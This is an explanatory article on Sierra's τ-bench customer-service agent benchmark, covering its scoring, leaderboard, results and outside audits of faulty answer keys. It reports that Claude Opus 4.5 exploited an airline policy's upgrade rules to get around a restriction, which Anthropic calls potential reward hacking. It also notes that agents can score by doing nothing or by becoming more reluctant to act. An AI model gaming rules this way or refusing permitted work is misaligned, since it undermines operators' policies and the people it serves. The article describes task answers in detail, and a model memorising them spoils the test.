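# Sierra's τ-bench leaderboard for tool-using conversational AI agents

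## How τ-bench tests and scores a customer-service agent

τ-bench (the Greek letter tau, for "tool-agent-user") is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, for AI agents that deal with customers. An agent in this sense is a language model that can call software tools as well as write messages. Each task puts the agent in the position of a support worker at a simulated business. A customer writes in, the agent talks with them, looks things up and changes records, and a program then checks whether the records came out right. The company Sierra published the benchmark in June 2024 with two businesses, a retailer and an airline. It added a telecom company in June 2025 under the name τ²-bench, and a banking business and voice calls in March 2026 under the name τ³-bench. Sierra also runs a public leaderboard that ranks language models on these tasks.

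Sierra sells customer-service agents to other companies. In *τ-bench*, its researchers Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) saw a gap in existing agent tests, which mostly gave the agent all the information at the start, involved no human along the way and required no knowledge of a particular business's rules. Sierra's launch post, *τ-Bench*, also criticized well-known tests such as WebArena and SWE-bench for typically reporting average performance without measuring reliability.

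### One retail task

Each simulated business is a domain, with its own database, tools, policy and tasks. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The agent cannot see the database directly, but it has 15 tools. Seven of them change the database, and the others look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human. The agent also receives the policy, the written rules of the business, as standing instructions before the conversation begins.

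Yao and colleagues illustrate the format with a customer called Mei Davis. A second language model, the user simulator, plays her from instructions that the agent never sees. She lives in zip code 80217 and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She must make both requests together. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is in debt, sad and very brief.

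The catch is in the policy, which allows one return or one exchange per delivered order. Mei therefore cannot have both, and a competent agent has to discover this and explain it to her. A correct conversation would go roughly like this:

1. The agent establishes who she is from her email address, or from her name and zip code. The policy requires this even if she offers her user ID.
2. It looks up her order, then the available versions of the pet bed and the chair, and works out what each choice would save.
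3. It tells her that the return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and that she must pick one.
4. She picks the return. The agent lists the details and waits for an explicit yes.
5. It calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card.

When Mei has nothing more to ask, the simulator emits a stop marker and the grading begins.

Neither side's wording is scripted. The simulator samples its messages with some randomness, so Mei phrases things differently on every run and may volunteer a fact in one run that the agent has to ask for in another. The correct outcome, however, has to stay the same. If Mei's instruction did not settle which payment method she prefers, for example, two equally good conversations could end with different databases. Sierra's researchers drafted an instruction for each task, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, read the trajectory (the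 full record of the conversation, including tool calls) and tightened the instruction until they saw no ambiguity left. For retail, they ran every task more than 40 times and inspected those the agent rarely or never solved. They acknowledge some bias from tuning the instructions with one particular model.

An agent can fail a task even when the conversation goes pleasantly. In one example from the paper, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The GPT-4o agent identified him, found a suitable keyboard, got his consent and made the exchange. That changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested", so when he brought up the thermostat, the tool returned an error and the agent transferred him to a human. The policy required the agent to collect all the items before calling the exchange tool. The final database contained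 one exchanged item instead of the correct two.

### The pass rule

Every task comes with an answer key: the changes to the database that a correct agent would make and, for some tasks, facts that it must tell the customer. The score for one conversation is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the answer key leads to, and 0 otherwise. The other factor, $r_{\text{output}}$, is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required facts. Because the two are multiplied, there is no partial credit. In Mei's case the only change to the database must be the return of the water bottle to the right card, and the strings "54.04" and "41.64" must both turn up somewhere in the agent's replies. An agent that made the correct return but never mentioned the $41.64 would score 0.

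The rule ignores the route. An agent can look up ten irrelevant orders, or explain itself clumsily, and lose nothing. This makes grading fast and repeatable, since no human or language model has to judge the conversation, but it also leaves a hole that Yao and colleagues point out themselves. They describe $r = 1$ as possibly necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation. Their example is an agent that issues the return without first asking Mei to confirm. That breaks the policy, yet the database ends up the same and the agent passes. (Whether the answer keys are always right is a separate problem.)

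One τ-bench experiment removed the policy from the agent's instructions, which gives an idea of how much a pass reveals about rule-following. GPT-4o's success rate in retail fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its passes there needed little beyond common sense and the tools. In the airline domain it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Airline rules are harder to guess. For example, the number of free checked bags depends on both membership tier and cabin class, and a customer can pay with at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards. The software also leaves many of these rules unenforced. The cancellation tool will cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it, so the agent has to apply the rule itself. A pass in the airline domain is therefore better evidence that an agent can follow unfamiliar rules than a pass in retail.

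### Measuring reliability with pass^k

A business cares whether an agent handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, pass^k (read "pass hat k"): the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Suppose the agent tries each of $T$ tasks $n$ times and succeeds $c_i$ times on task $i$. The estimate is

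$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For each task, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ attempts, and $\binom{c_i}{k}$ of those picks contain only successes. When $k = 1$, the fraction is $c_i/n$, the plain success rate. The τ-bench paper uses pass^1 as its main figure for comparing agents.

If an agent solves a task in 3 of 4 trials, its pass^1 on that task is 3/4, or 0.75. Three of the six possible pairs of trials contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. One of the four possible triples contains three successes, so pass^3 is 0.25, and pass^4 is 0 because one trial failed. Counting combinations this way gives an unbiased estimate. Squaring the success rate would give 0.56 for pass^2 here, and over many tasks it gives estimates that are too high on average.

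Researchers who test code-writing models commonly use a similarly named measure, pass@k, the chance that *at least one* of $k$ attempts succeeds. Its estimate is the average over tasks of $1 - \binom{n-c_i}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. This suits programming, where automatic tests can pick a working program out of a batch, but a customer gets only one conversation. As $k$ grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises, so the same agent can look excellent on pass@k and poor on pass^k.

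The measure also distinguishes between agents with the same average score. An agent that always solves one half of the tasks and never the other half has a pass^1 of 0.5, and so does an agent that solves every task in exactly two of its four trials.

| k | pass^k, one task solved 3 times in 4 | pass@k, same task | pass^k, steady agent | pass^k, erratic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
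| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt would average about 0.06 on pass^4 rather than exactly 0, because it would pass some tasks four times in a row by luck. If a steady agent always fails the same half of its tasks, a company could send those to human staff and trust the agent with the rest. The company couldn't divide the work this way with an erratic agent, which might fail any task.

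### Telecom and dual control

In the retail and airline domains, the customer supplies requests and facts, but only the agent can act on the simulated world. In technical support, the customer often has the device that needs fixing. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a telecom domain with dual control, in which both agent and customer can change the state of the simulated world. The agent has tools for the company's customer records and can, for example, enable roaming on a line. The simulated customer has 30 tools for a mock phone, half for reading its state and half for changing it.

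In the sample task, John Smith's phone showed "No Service" because airplane mode was on and the SIM card had come loose. The agent asked him to check the connection. The phone showed both faults, but he mentioned only that airplane mode was on and that there were no signal bars. The agent told him to turn airplane mode off. When that did not restore the signal, it asked about the SIM card, learned that the phone did not recognise it, and had him take it out and put it back, after which the signal returned. The agent never saw the phone, so it had to work out the fault from what John chose to mention, and could fix it only by telling him what to do.

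For retail and airline, people wrote the tasks by hand. Telecom tasks come from a generator that combines small problems, each defined by three kinds of function:

- Initialization functions create the fault, for instance by turning airplane mode on.
- Solution functions are the tool calls that repair it, here switching airplane mode off again.
- Assertion functions state what must be true at the end, such as that the phone's service status is "connected".

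The small problems fall into 15 groups, and a task takes at most one from each group so that its problems cannot contradict each other. The generator runs the initialization functions, applies the solutions, and confirms that every assertion then holds and that the task stays unsolved until the last solution is in place. This yields 2,285 tasks, from which 114 were chosen to balance three kinds of complaint (no service, no mobile data, no picture messages) and the number of problems per task, from two to nine.

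| Domain | Tasks | Company's database | Who can act | What decides a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 115 | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | Agent | Final database and required facts |
| Airline | 50 | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations | Agent | Final database and required facts |
| Telecom | 114 (of 2,285) | 4 customers, 9 lines, 5 plans | Agent and customer | Assertions about the final state |

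These are the sizes in the original papers. Retail has since lost a task, and *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) lists 114 retail tasks and 278 across the three domains.

In telecom, the assertions alone decide whether the agent passes. Barres and colleagues do not argue for this choice at length, but it suits the task. Mei Davis's return has one correct record, so an exact comparison of databases makes sense. John Smith wants a working phone, and he may harmlessly toggle a setting back and forth or run extra checks along the way. An assertion checks whether the problem he called about is fixed. However, an agent that skips the policy's diagnostic steps and finds the repair by chance gets full marks. Yao and colleagues had already acknowledged this kind of weakness in retail, and it may be slightly worse in telecom.

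### First results

The scores in the 2024 paper were low. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, ranked first of twelve models, completing 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus completed 44.2% and 34.7%, and Meta's Llama 3 70B just under 15% of each. GPT-4o's pass^8 in retail was below 25%. In its launch post, Sierra described this as a one-in-four chance of resolving the same issue for eight different customers. That description is slightly generous, since the eight simulated customers follow identical instructions and differ only in how they express themselves.

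If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on each retail task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. A value anywhere near 25% means that its successes were concentrated in tasks it solved almost every time, so it was more like the steady agent above than the erratic one.

Yao and colleagues also reviewed one GPT-4o conversation for each of the 115 retail tasks. Forty had failed, four of them because of typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which the researchers then fixed. Of the remaining 36, a little over half involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer. A quarter were wrong decisions like the one in Yusuf Rossi's case, and about a fifth were requests that the agent only partly completed. In one, a customer wanted the address corrected on all her orders, and the agent corrected it on one.

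By the time of the 2025 paper, models had improved on the older retail and airline domains. GPT-4.1 passed 74% of retail tasks and 56% of airline tasks, but only 34% of telecom tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 42% of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 49%.

To measure how much of the difficulty came from working through a customer, Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without one. The agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled all the tools, including the phone's. Having to guide a user instead lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are a critical bottleneck. The evidence for this is stronger for o4-mini than for GPT-4.1, which would have passed only about 52% of the tasks even with control of every tool, so it lost more to diagnosing the fault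 than to guiding the customer through the repair. The comparison is also imperfect because the written summary states what counts as success, which an agent in a live conversation has to find out. Long repairs went badly in both arrangements, and with a customer involved, success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

All of these scores are now out of date. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a re-implementation in the UK government's collection of AI tests, quotes leaderboard scores of 81.6% in retail, 62.5% in airline and 95.8% in telecom for GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. GPT-5 scored highest in telecom, which had been the hardest domain for GPT-4.1.

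## The case for the leaderboard and how AI labs use it

GPT-5's scores come from taubench.com, Sierra's leaderboard site. In *τ-Bench leaderboard*, the post that introduced the site, Sierra complained that labs often publish results with little detail. A reader might learn that a model passed 80% of the tasks, but rarely which prompts the lab used or how much computing it allowed. Sierra responded by publishing the conversations along with the scores. The older argument for the test itself is that a program can check the outcome and repeated trials show whether an agent is consistent.

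### Checking outcomes and repeating trials

Sierra presents grading by records as a strength. In the banking domain, a pass depends on updates such as freezing a card or opening a dispute, "rather than on how polished or convincing the conversation sounds". Comparing two databases also avoids a bias that can arise when a language model does the grading. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses panels of three judge models for one of its benchmarks because a single judge may favour work from its own model family.

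Sierra has nevertheless accepted models as judges where wording matters. In its newer benchmark, *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), AI systems have to build a customer-service agent. A program checks the final database, but judge models grade some of the agent's messages against a rubric.

The argument for repeated trials is easiest to see in the first τ-bench leaderboard, a table in Sierra's 2024 *tau-bench* code repository. The table gave pass^k for k from one to four, and a selection of its rows appears below. An "Act" agent chooses its next action directly, while a "ReAct" agent first writes out its reasoning.

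| Agent | Domain | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Retail | 69.2% | 57.6% | 50.9% | 46.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Retail | 62.6% | 50.6% | 43.5% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | Retail | 60.4% | 49.1% | 43.0% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o, Act | Airline | 36.5% | 21.7% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o, ReAct | Airline | 32.5% | 23.3% | 18.5% | 16.0% |

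The best model in the retail part of the table succeeded in more than two thirds of its attempts but solved fewer than half of the tasks four times in a row.

In the airline rows, Act is ahead on a single attempt, but ReAct is ahead on two or more. This reversal illustrates Sierra's argument that one-time tests miss something, though the evidence is thin because the pass^4 figures correspond to seven of the 50 airline tasks for Act and eight for ReAct. The fall from pass^1 to pass^4 within each row is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

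### Publishing the conversations

The 2024 table listed only scores, with question marks in place of some models' results, so readers could not tell why one agent beat another. Sierra released τ²-bench in June 2025 and later opened taubench.com alongside version 0.2.0 of the benchmark's code. According to Sierra, each entry links to experiment data, complete trajectories and the public code. The site has one viewer for the tasks and another for stepping through recorded conversations to see where two models diverge.

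Princeton University runs a separate leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, which ranked agents on Sierra's airline tasks. In December 2025 its maintainers removed all results for one scaffold (the prompts and code around a model) because the scaffold's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. The agents had, in effect, seen some of the answers. No one could have detected this from pass rates, but anyone who opened the examples file could find it. The case supports publishing scaffolds at least as strongly as publishing trajectories, because a conversation by an agent that has seen the answer may look like one by a capable agent that hasn't.

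### Submitting a result

Anyone can submit a result. Sierra's instructions for τ²-bench lay out the procedure:

1. The entrant runs an agent on every task in retail, airline and telecom. The agent model and its settings must be the same in all three domains, and so must the user simulator and its settings. Sierra's example uses four trials per task, which the pass^4 column requires. For 278 tasks, that makes 1,112 conversations.
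2. A command in Sierra's software checks the trajectory files, computes pass^1 to pass^4 and asks for the model's name, the organization and a contact address. It puts all of this into a package.
3. A second command checks that the package is complete and that the settings match across domains.
4. The entrant opens a pull request, a public proposal to add the files to Sierra's repository. Once Sierra accepts it, the scores appear on the site.

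These rules block some easy ways to inflate a score. Entrants cannot leave out the hardest tasks, or use one model tuned for telecom and another for airline. Sierra's software computes pass^k, so entrants cannot substitute a formula that gives higher scores, such as pass@k. Each entrant must use one user simulator throughout, but different entrants may use different simulators to play the customer.

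Sierra marks a submission as verified if it includes the trajectories, and describes this as independent validation that confirms the reported results. It does not name the validators. A validator can use the trajectories to replay the tool calls and recompute the score, which can catch mistakes and invented numbers. This check can't show how many runs the entrant made before choosing which to submit, or whether the model was trained on the tasks. Training is a practical concern because Sierra's own software includes a mode for training agents on part of the task set, and the leaderboard uses the complete set.

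The leaderboard also labels each entry's scaffold as "standard" if it is Sierra's default or "custom" if it is a modified version, such as one with extra prompting or several models working together. A custom entry's score therefore reflects the entrant's engineering as well as the model.

Sierra opened the leaderboard to banking and voice results when it released τ³-bench on March 18, 2026. It kept the instruction to evaluate on the complete base set of tasks. The release also included more than 75 corrections to the tasks, so airline and retail scores from before the release come from a slightly different test than later scores.

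### Scores in model launches

Anthropic was the first large lab to feature τ-bench prominently. When it launched the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, it announced state-of-the-art results on the benchmark. This was the original version of τ-bench, which covered only retail and airline tasks, and Sierra's table shows a gain over the June model of 6.6 percentage points in retail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then became the top performer. Sierra reports that Anthropic's model cards, the technical documents that accompany its models, also began to discuss pass^k.

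Sierra also credits pass^k with prompting Anthropic to build longer reasoning into Claude. That is hard to accept as stated, because Anthropic had plenty of other reasons to develop longer reasoning, which also helps with mathematics and programming. The narrower claim that Anthropic adopted Sierra's way of reporting consistency is more plausible.

Other labs followed, and by the time taubench.com opened, Sierra could list OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen among those that had featured the benchmark in their releases. Labs came to quote the telecom domain of τ²-bench particularly often. The *Tau2 Telecom* page on LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists 30 models, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first at 99.3%. It labels all 30 scores as self-reported and none as verified. These labels are LLM Stats' own, and some of the models may have verified entries on taubench.com. Even so, labs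 mostly measure the scores they announce at launch themselves, which is the practice Sierra set out to improve.

Far fewer τ³-bench scores were in circulation by mid-2026. LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* listed four in June, all self-reported, and the highest was 72.9% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. It is unclear what this score measures. It is very unlikely to be a banking score, since the best banking result Sierra knew of in May was 37.4%. It may be an average of the four text domains, since scores of about 85% on the three older domains and 37% on banking would average 73%. A reader who sees only "τ³-bench: 72.9%" might reasonably take it for a score on the new material.

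### Use by independent testers

Outside groups that run the tasks themselves provide a better check on the official scores. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Evals found these pass rates for GPT-5:

| Domain | Inspect Evals | Standard error | Sierra's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 82.5% | 3.6 points | 81.6% |
| Airline | 58.0% | 7.1 points | 62.5% |
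| Telecom | 93.9% | 2.3 points | 95.8% |

All three differences are smaller than one standard error, even though Inspect Evals ran each task once instead of four times and set no message limit, while the leaderboard's limit was 100. This supports the official scores, at least for this model. But with one trial per task, a gap of several points between two models in the airline domain could easily be due to chance, and running four trials only reduces that risk.

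Artificial Analysis includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, which ranks models by a weighted average of many tests. The index used the telecom domain until June 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with the τ³-bench banking domain, which it expected to separate the leading models better. The banking domain made up 14% of the index, and only two components counted for more. In August, Artificial Analysis switched to Sierra's updated version of the banking tasks, which had a corrected grader.

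By September 2026 banking's share of the index had fallen to 5%, and Artificial Analysis replaced it with AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows developed with the software company Zapier. Version 5 of the index contains no τ domain. Artificial Analysis explained its recent changes together, saying it wanted tests closer to real work, more private tasks that nobody could game, and less saturation (leading models scoring too close to the maximum to tell apart). Saturation is unlikely to be the main reason for dropping banking, because the best models still failed about half of its tasks. Privacy is a more likely reason, since the 657 tasks of AutomationBench-AA are secret and Sierra's are public.

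Sierra's method has fared better than τ-bench's place in the index. AutomationBench-AA also runs agents in simulated business software and uses a program rather than a model to check the final state. Unlike τ-bench, it gives partial credit, but an agent that breaks a rule along the way scores zero for the task. Another Artificial Analysis test, on data analysis, reports pass^5, so the requirement to succeed in every attempt has spread beyond customer service. Researchers have borrowed the format too. Sierra points to MedAgentBench, which cites τ-bench as a model and puts agents in a simulated medical records system.

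### The latest official results

Sierra's most recent published figures date from spring 2026 and differ widely between parts of the benchmark. For the older domains in text, Ray and colleagues report a top score of about 85%, shared by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In voice, where the agent handles the same tasks over a simulated phone call, xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 led in April with 67%. The best voice model in August 2025 scored 30%.

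Banking was much harder. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and some of its tools appear only in those documents. At the March release, GPT-5.2 led with 25.5% on pass^1, but Sierra reports that it scored only 9.3% on pass^4. On May 13, Barres, one of the benchmark's creators, gave the best pass^1 as 37.4%.

All three companies named for text have since released stronger models. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists later runs of the banking tasks, with Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, xAI's Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Artificial Analysis ran these tests itself, so the scores are not entries in Sierra's ranking. A lead of less than one point is also weak evidence that Qwen3.8 Max is the best of the three.

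### Sierra's commercial interest

Sierra sells customer-service agents, and its posts about the benchmark end with an invitation to find out what Sierra can do for the reader's business. The leaderboard mainly ranks language models, not rival companies' finished products, so Sierra is not grading its direct competitors. But it could still benefit from the results, because a company that sees well-known models fail many ordinary service tasks may decide it needs a specialist to make them dependable.

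The benchmark's openness answers much of this concern. Sierra publishes the τ²-bench repository under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. If Sierra had biased the grading toward a favoured model, Inspect Evals or Artificial Analysis could have noticed when they ran the tasks. Outsiders have also changed the test, and Sierra credits many of the 2026 corrections to an audit by Amazon and proposals from several contributors, including Anthropic. Amazon and Anthropic develop their own models, so their proposals deserve the same scrutiny, but those proposals are also public. Reviewers for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the papers on τ²-bench, banking and voice in 2026.

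Sierra still controls what the benchmark measures. Its researchers chose the businesses, wrote most of the rules and decided which outcomes are correct, and the company decides which submissions to accept. Outsiders can rerun the telecom tasks exactly, but they may still doubt that the tasks resemble the calls a telecom company receives.

Sierra now acknowledges that openness also has a drawback. Shi and colleagues warn that a model could recall the public domains' rules from its training data. For *τ^τ-Bench* they therefore replaced every policy value in the airline and retail domains, such as fees and limits, and wrote a second set of 53 tasks to keep private. Private tasks are harder to memorize, but outsiders can't inspect them and so have to trust Sierra on that part of its work, which the public leaderboard was meant to make unnecessary.

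## Are the answer keys and the pass rule correct?

Sierra's tasks and grading code are public, and several outside groups have checked them. They found some tasks that an agent can pass without any skill and others that it can pass only by breaking the airline's rules.

### Passing by doing nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten popular agent benchmarks, including τ-bench, against their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The checklist has 43 items, according to co-author Daniel Kang's summary, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. Many of the items concern whether an agent needs the skill being tested to complete the task, and whether a passing grade means that the agent completed it.

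An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In a conference talk, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu compared the airline figure with the 35% that OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored.

Suppose a customer wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, sees that the policy forbids a refund, and refuses. Refusing changes no records, so the answer key for this task is the original database. An agent that says and does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too if the key requires no facts in the agent's messages.

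The silent agent does even better on pass^k, Sierra's reliability measure. It passes the same 19 airline tasks every time, so it scores 38% for every k. GPT-4o scored at most 16% on pass^4 in the 2024 airline table.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as overestimating performance by 38%, but that is the upper limit. An agent that tries to help passes a refusal task only if it resists a request that it should turn down. When Sierra's researchers removed the policy, GPT-4o scored 10.8% on the airline tasks, which means it failed, on average, at least 13 of the 19 that an agent can pass by doing nothing. So the refusal tasks do test something, but an agent that never acts still scores 38%, and a model could gain points by becoming more reluctant to act without getting any better at customer service.

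Zhu and colleagues found a second shortcut in 2% of airline tasks (about one) and 3.6% of retail tasks (about four). In these tasks, the answer key is text from the database, and the grader only searches the agent's messages for it, so an agent that dumped the whole database into the chat would pass. They report a 40% overestimate for agents that list every possible answer, which seems to be the 2% of airline tasks added to the 38% for doing nothing. The flaw is minor in practice because anyone who opened the trajectory would notice the dump.

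The larger flaw remained in τ²-bench, which kept the same pass rule for airline tasks. The checklist includes one easy remedy, which is for benchmark developers to report baselines. If the leaderboard listed the score of an agent that does nothing, readers could see the effective minimum score.

### Wrong answer keys

Other tasks count correct behavior as failure. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (*SABER*, 2025) were developing a safeguard that makes an agent confirm any action that changes records. They doubted the scores, so they went through every airline and retail task by hand.

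One of the wrong keys concerns a customer called Ethan Martin, whose flight was delayed. The airline's policy lets the agent offer a travel certificate for a delay, but only after confirming the facts, and only if the customer changes or cancels the reservation. Martin wants to do neither, so the agent should look up his profile and reservation and give him nothing. But the key included a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy and issuing a certificate for that exact amount.

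The audit lists other kinds of error. One key had seats booked for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson when the customer had asked for Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson. Another included a charge for two bags that should have been free. A retail key included an exchange of a product for the identical product, which the policy forbids. Some keys accepted only one of several good outcomes, for example accepting a booking with no free bags but not the same booking with three.

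Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors capped airline scores at roughly 70% and retail scores at around 92%. That corresponds to about 15 of the 50 airline tasks and 9 of the 115 retail tasks. An agent can still exceed these caps by making the same mistake as the answer key. They also found that 31 airline instructions and 53 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a simulated customer might have to pay with "the credit card" while having two cards on file, only one of which matches the key. Sierra's researchers had tried to remove such ambiguities by running the retail tasks many times, but repeated runs won't reveal this ambiguity if the model picks the same card every time.

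The Amazon team released a corrected set, τ-bench Verified, and ran three models on both versions. These are the scores without the safeguard, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

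GPT-5 moved from last to first in the airline domain. The original order was unreliable, since a six-point gap over 150 conversations per model could easily be chance. The difference in gains is harder to attribute to chance, because GPT-5 rose by 34 points and Qwen3-Thinking by only 9. Perhaps GPT-5 had been following the policy in tasks where the answer key was wrong. The table isn't enough to confirm this because the team also rewrote customers' instructions, and clearer instructions make a task easier even if its key was already right.

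Several of the corrections also matter little, because they only allow a different order of tool calls or delete a stray calculation from the key, and the pass rule ignores both as long as the final records match. At least one correction is doubtful. It removes a cancellation from an airline key on the grounds that the agent must first ask which of two reservations to cancel. But the key describes the records at the end of the conversation, after the customer has answered. Unless the customer's new instructions rule out a cancellation, an agent that asks and then cancels would now fail.

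Correcting the keys doesn't stop agents from passing tasks by doing nothing, either. Ethan Martin's corrected key no longer includes the $150 certificate, so the right outcome is an unchanged database, and an agent that does nothing now passes his task. At least three of the airline corrections have this effect. Four do the opposite, adding a cancellation, booking or flight change where the old key had none.

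Princeton HAL, which runs the separate airline leaderboard, says on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the 50 original tasks have known faults. This count probably isn't independent, since the page links to the Amazon paper, whose airline list also has 24 entries. Princeton does mention one fault that isn't on Amazon's list: some tasks refer to dates that have already passed, which makes the customer's request impossible.

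Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* drops the faulty tasks and scores agents on the remaining 26. The best of 13 agents passes 83.1% of them, compared with a best score of 58.8% on all 50 tasks. If the two tables cover the same 13 agents, their averages imply that agents passed about 62% of the sound tasks and 25% of the faulty ones. Dropping the faulty tasks also widens the gap between the best and worst agents from 37.5 points to 51, which fits Amazon's complaint that the faults blurred differences between models. However, the clean test is so small that a single task is worth almost four points.

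τ-bench's database comparison is mechanical, but someone has to decide what the correct database is. That decision requires judgment and introduces most of the error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a Princeton paper, nevertheless praises the comparison for providing "unambiguous success criteria" and eliminating subjectivity.

### The Claude Opus 4.5 case

Even a carefully written answer key can omit a good answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a τ²-bench task in which a distressed airline customer wants to move a trip by two days. The customer has a basic economy ticket, which the policy doesn't allow the agent to change to another flight, so the expected answer is to refuse.

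Claude Opus 4.5 found another clause in the policy. Any reservation, including basic economy, can change cabin as long as the flights stay the same. The model therefore reasoned as follows:

1. Upgrade the customer from basic economy to economy or business, which the policy allows for an extra charge.
2. Change the flights, which the policy allows for any ticket that is no longer basic economy.

The grader marked this as a failure. Anthropic calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and says nobody had anticipated it. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its model's failure as a sign of intelligence, but the Amazon audit gives its reading some support. For a different airline task, in which Ivan Rossi wants a nonstop flight, Cuadron and colleagues restate the rule for basic economy as "upgrade to economy before changing".

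Anthropic's system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.5*, gives a less flattering description of the model. It says the model exploited the upgrade rules to reach an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent, in some cases with the option of downgrading the ticket again afterwards. The behaviour appeared without any instruction and persisted across several versions of the model during evaluation. It stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to explicitly rule out every path to a modification. In its launch post, Anthropic concedes that finding clever ways around constraints could in other contexts count as reward hacking, in which a model games its objective.

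Whether the mark was fair depends on whether an agent should follow a rule's wording or its purpose. An airline that sells cheap, unchangeable tickets might well want the agent to refuse, especially if the customer could downgrade afterwards, but another airline might be happy to sell the upgrade. The original policy doesn't settle this, so the failure is weak evidence about the model's skill and only slightly better evidence about whether it obeys rules.

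A single accepted outcome works only if the person who wrote the task thought of every permitted solution. This problem grows as models improve, because stronger models are more likely to find a solution the writer missed. τ-bench Verified lists alternatives in some cases. For one retail cancellation, it accepts either "ordered by mistake" or "no longer needed" as the reason. But a list can only contain solutions that somebody has already found. Clearer rules seem more promising, since rewording the policy was enough to change what Opus 4.5 did.

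### What Sierra fixed

Sierra accepted much of the criticism and drew on the Amazon audit for the more than 75 task fixes in τ³-bench. According to Sierra's repository, the fixes remove incorrect expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions, correct impossible constraints and add missing fallback behaviours. The repository lists fixes in airline, retail and banking, but Sierra's announcement mentions airline, retail and telecom, so it is unclear how much of telecom changed.

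The 2024 code still contains the old tasks. The software vendor Future AGI points out that it now carries a warning that "the tasks in this repo are not updated". An agent tested on that version will still fail if it withholds Ethan Martin's $150.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, an IBM audit from August 2026 by Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, had two language models rate all 50 corrected airline tasks from 1 to 10. They rated how well the expected behaviour fits the customer's request and how well it fits the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings averaged 3.5 for the request and 5.3 for the policy, and GPT-5.4's averaged 4.5 and 3.8. These scores are roughly as low as those for practice benchmarks that two small Llama models had helped to write.

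That is weak evidence that the keys are still wrong. Koren and colleagues caution that τ³-bench usually specifies only the final outcome, such as whether to approve a cancellation, while their judges also penalise missing steps. The two judges also disagree on which of the two fits is worse.

Koren and colleagues' figures on coverage are more informative, because the judges worked them out from the customer's request and the database, without using the expected behaviour. Only 31% of the airline's rules, according to Claude, or 46%, according to GPT-5.4, are tested in three or more tasks by a customer who wants something the rule forbids. Each of the other rules has at most two such tasks, so a model that always gave in to customers on one of them would lose at most four points for it. Koren and colleagues left out retail because most of its tasks lack a written description of the expected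 behaviour.

### Breaking the rules on the way to a pass

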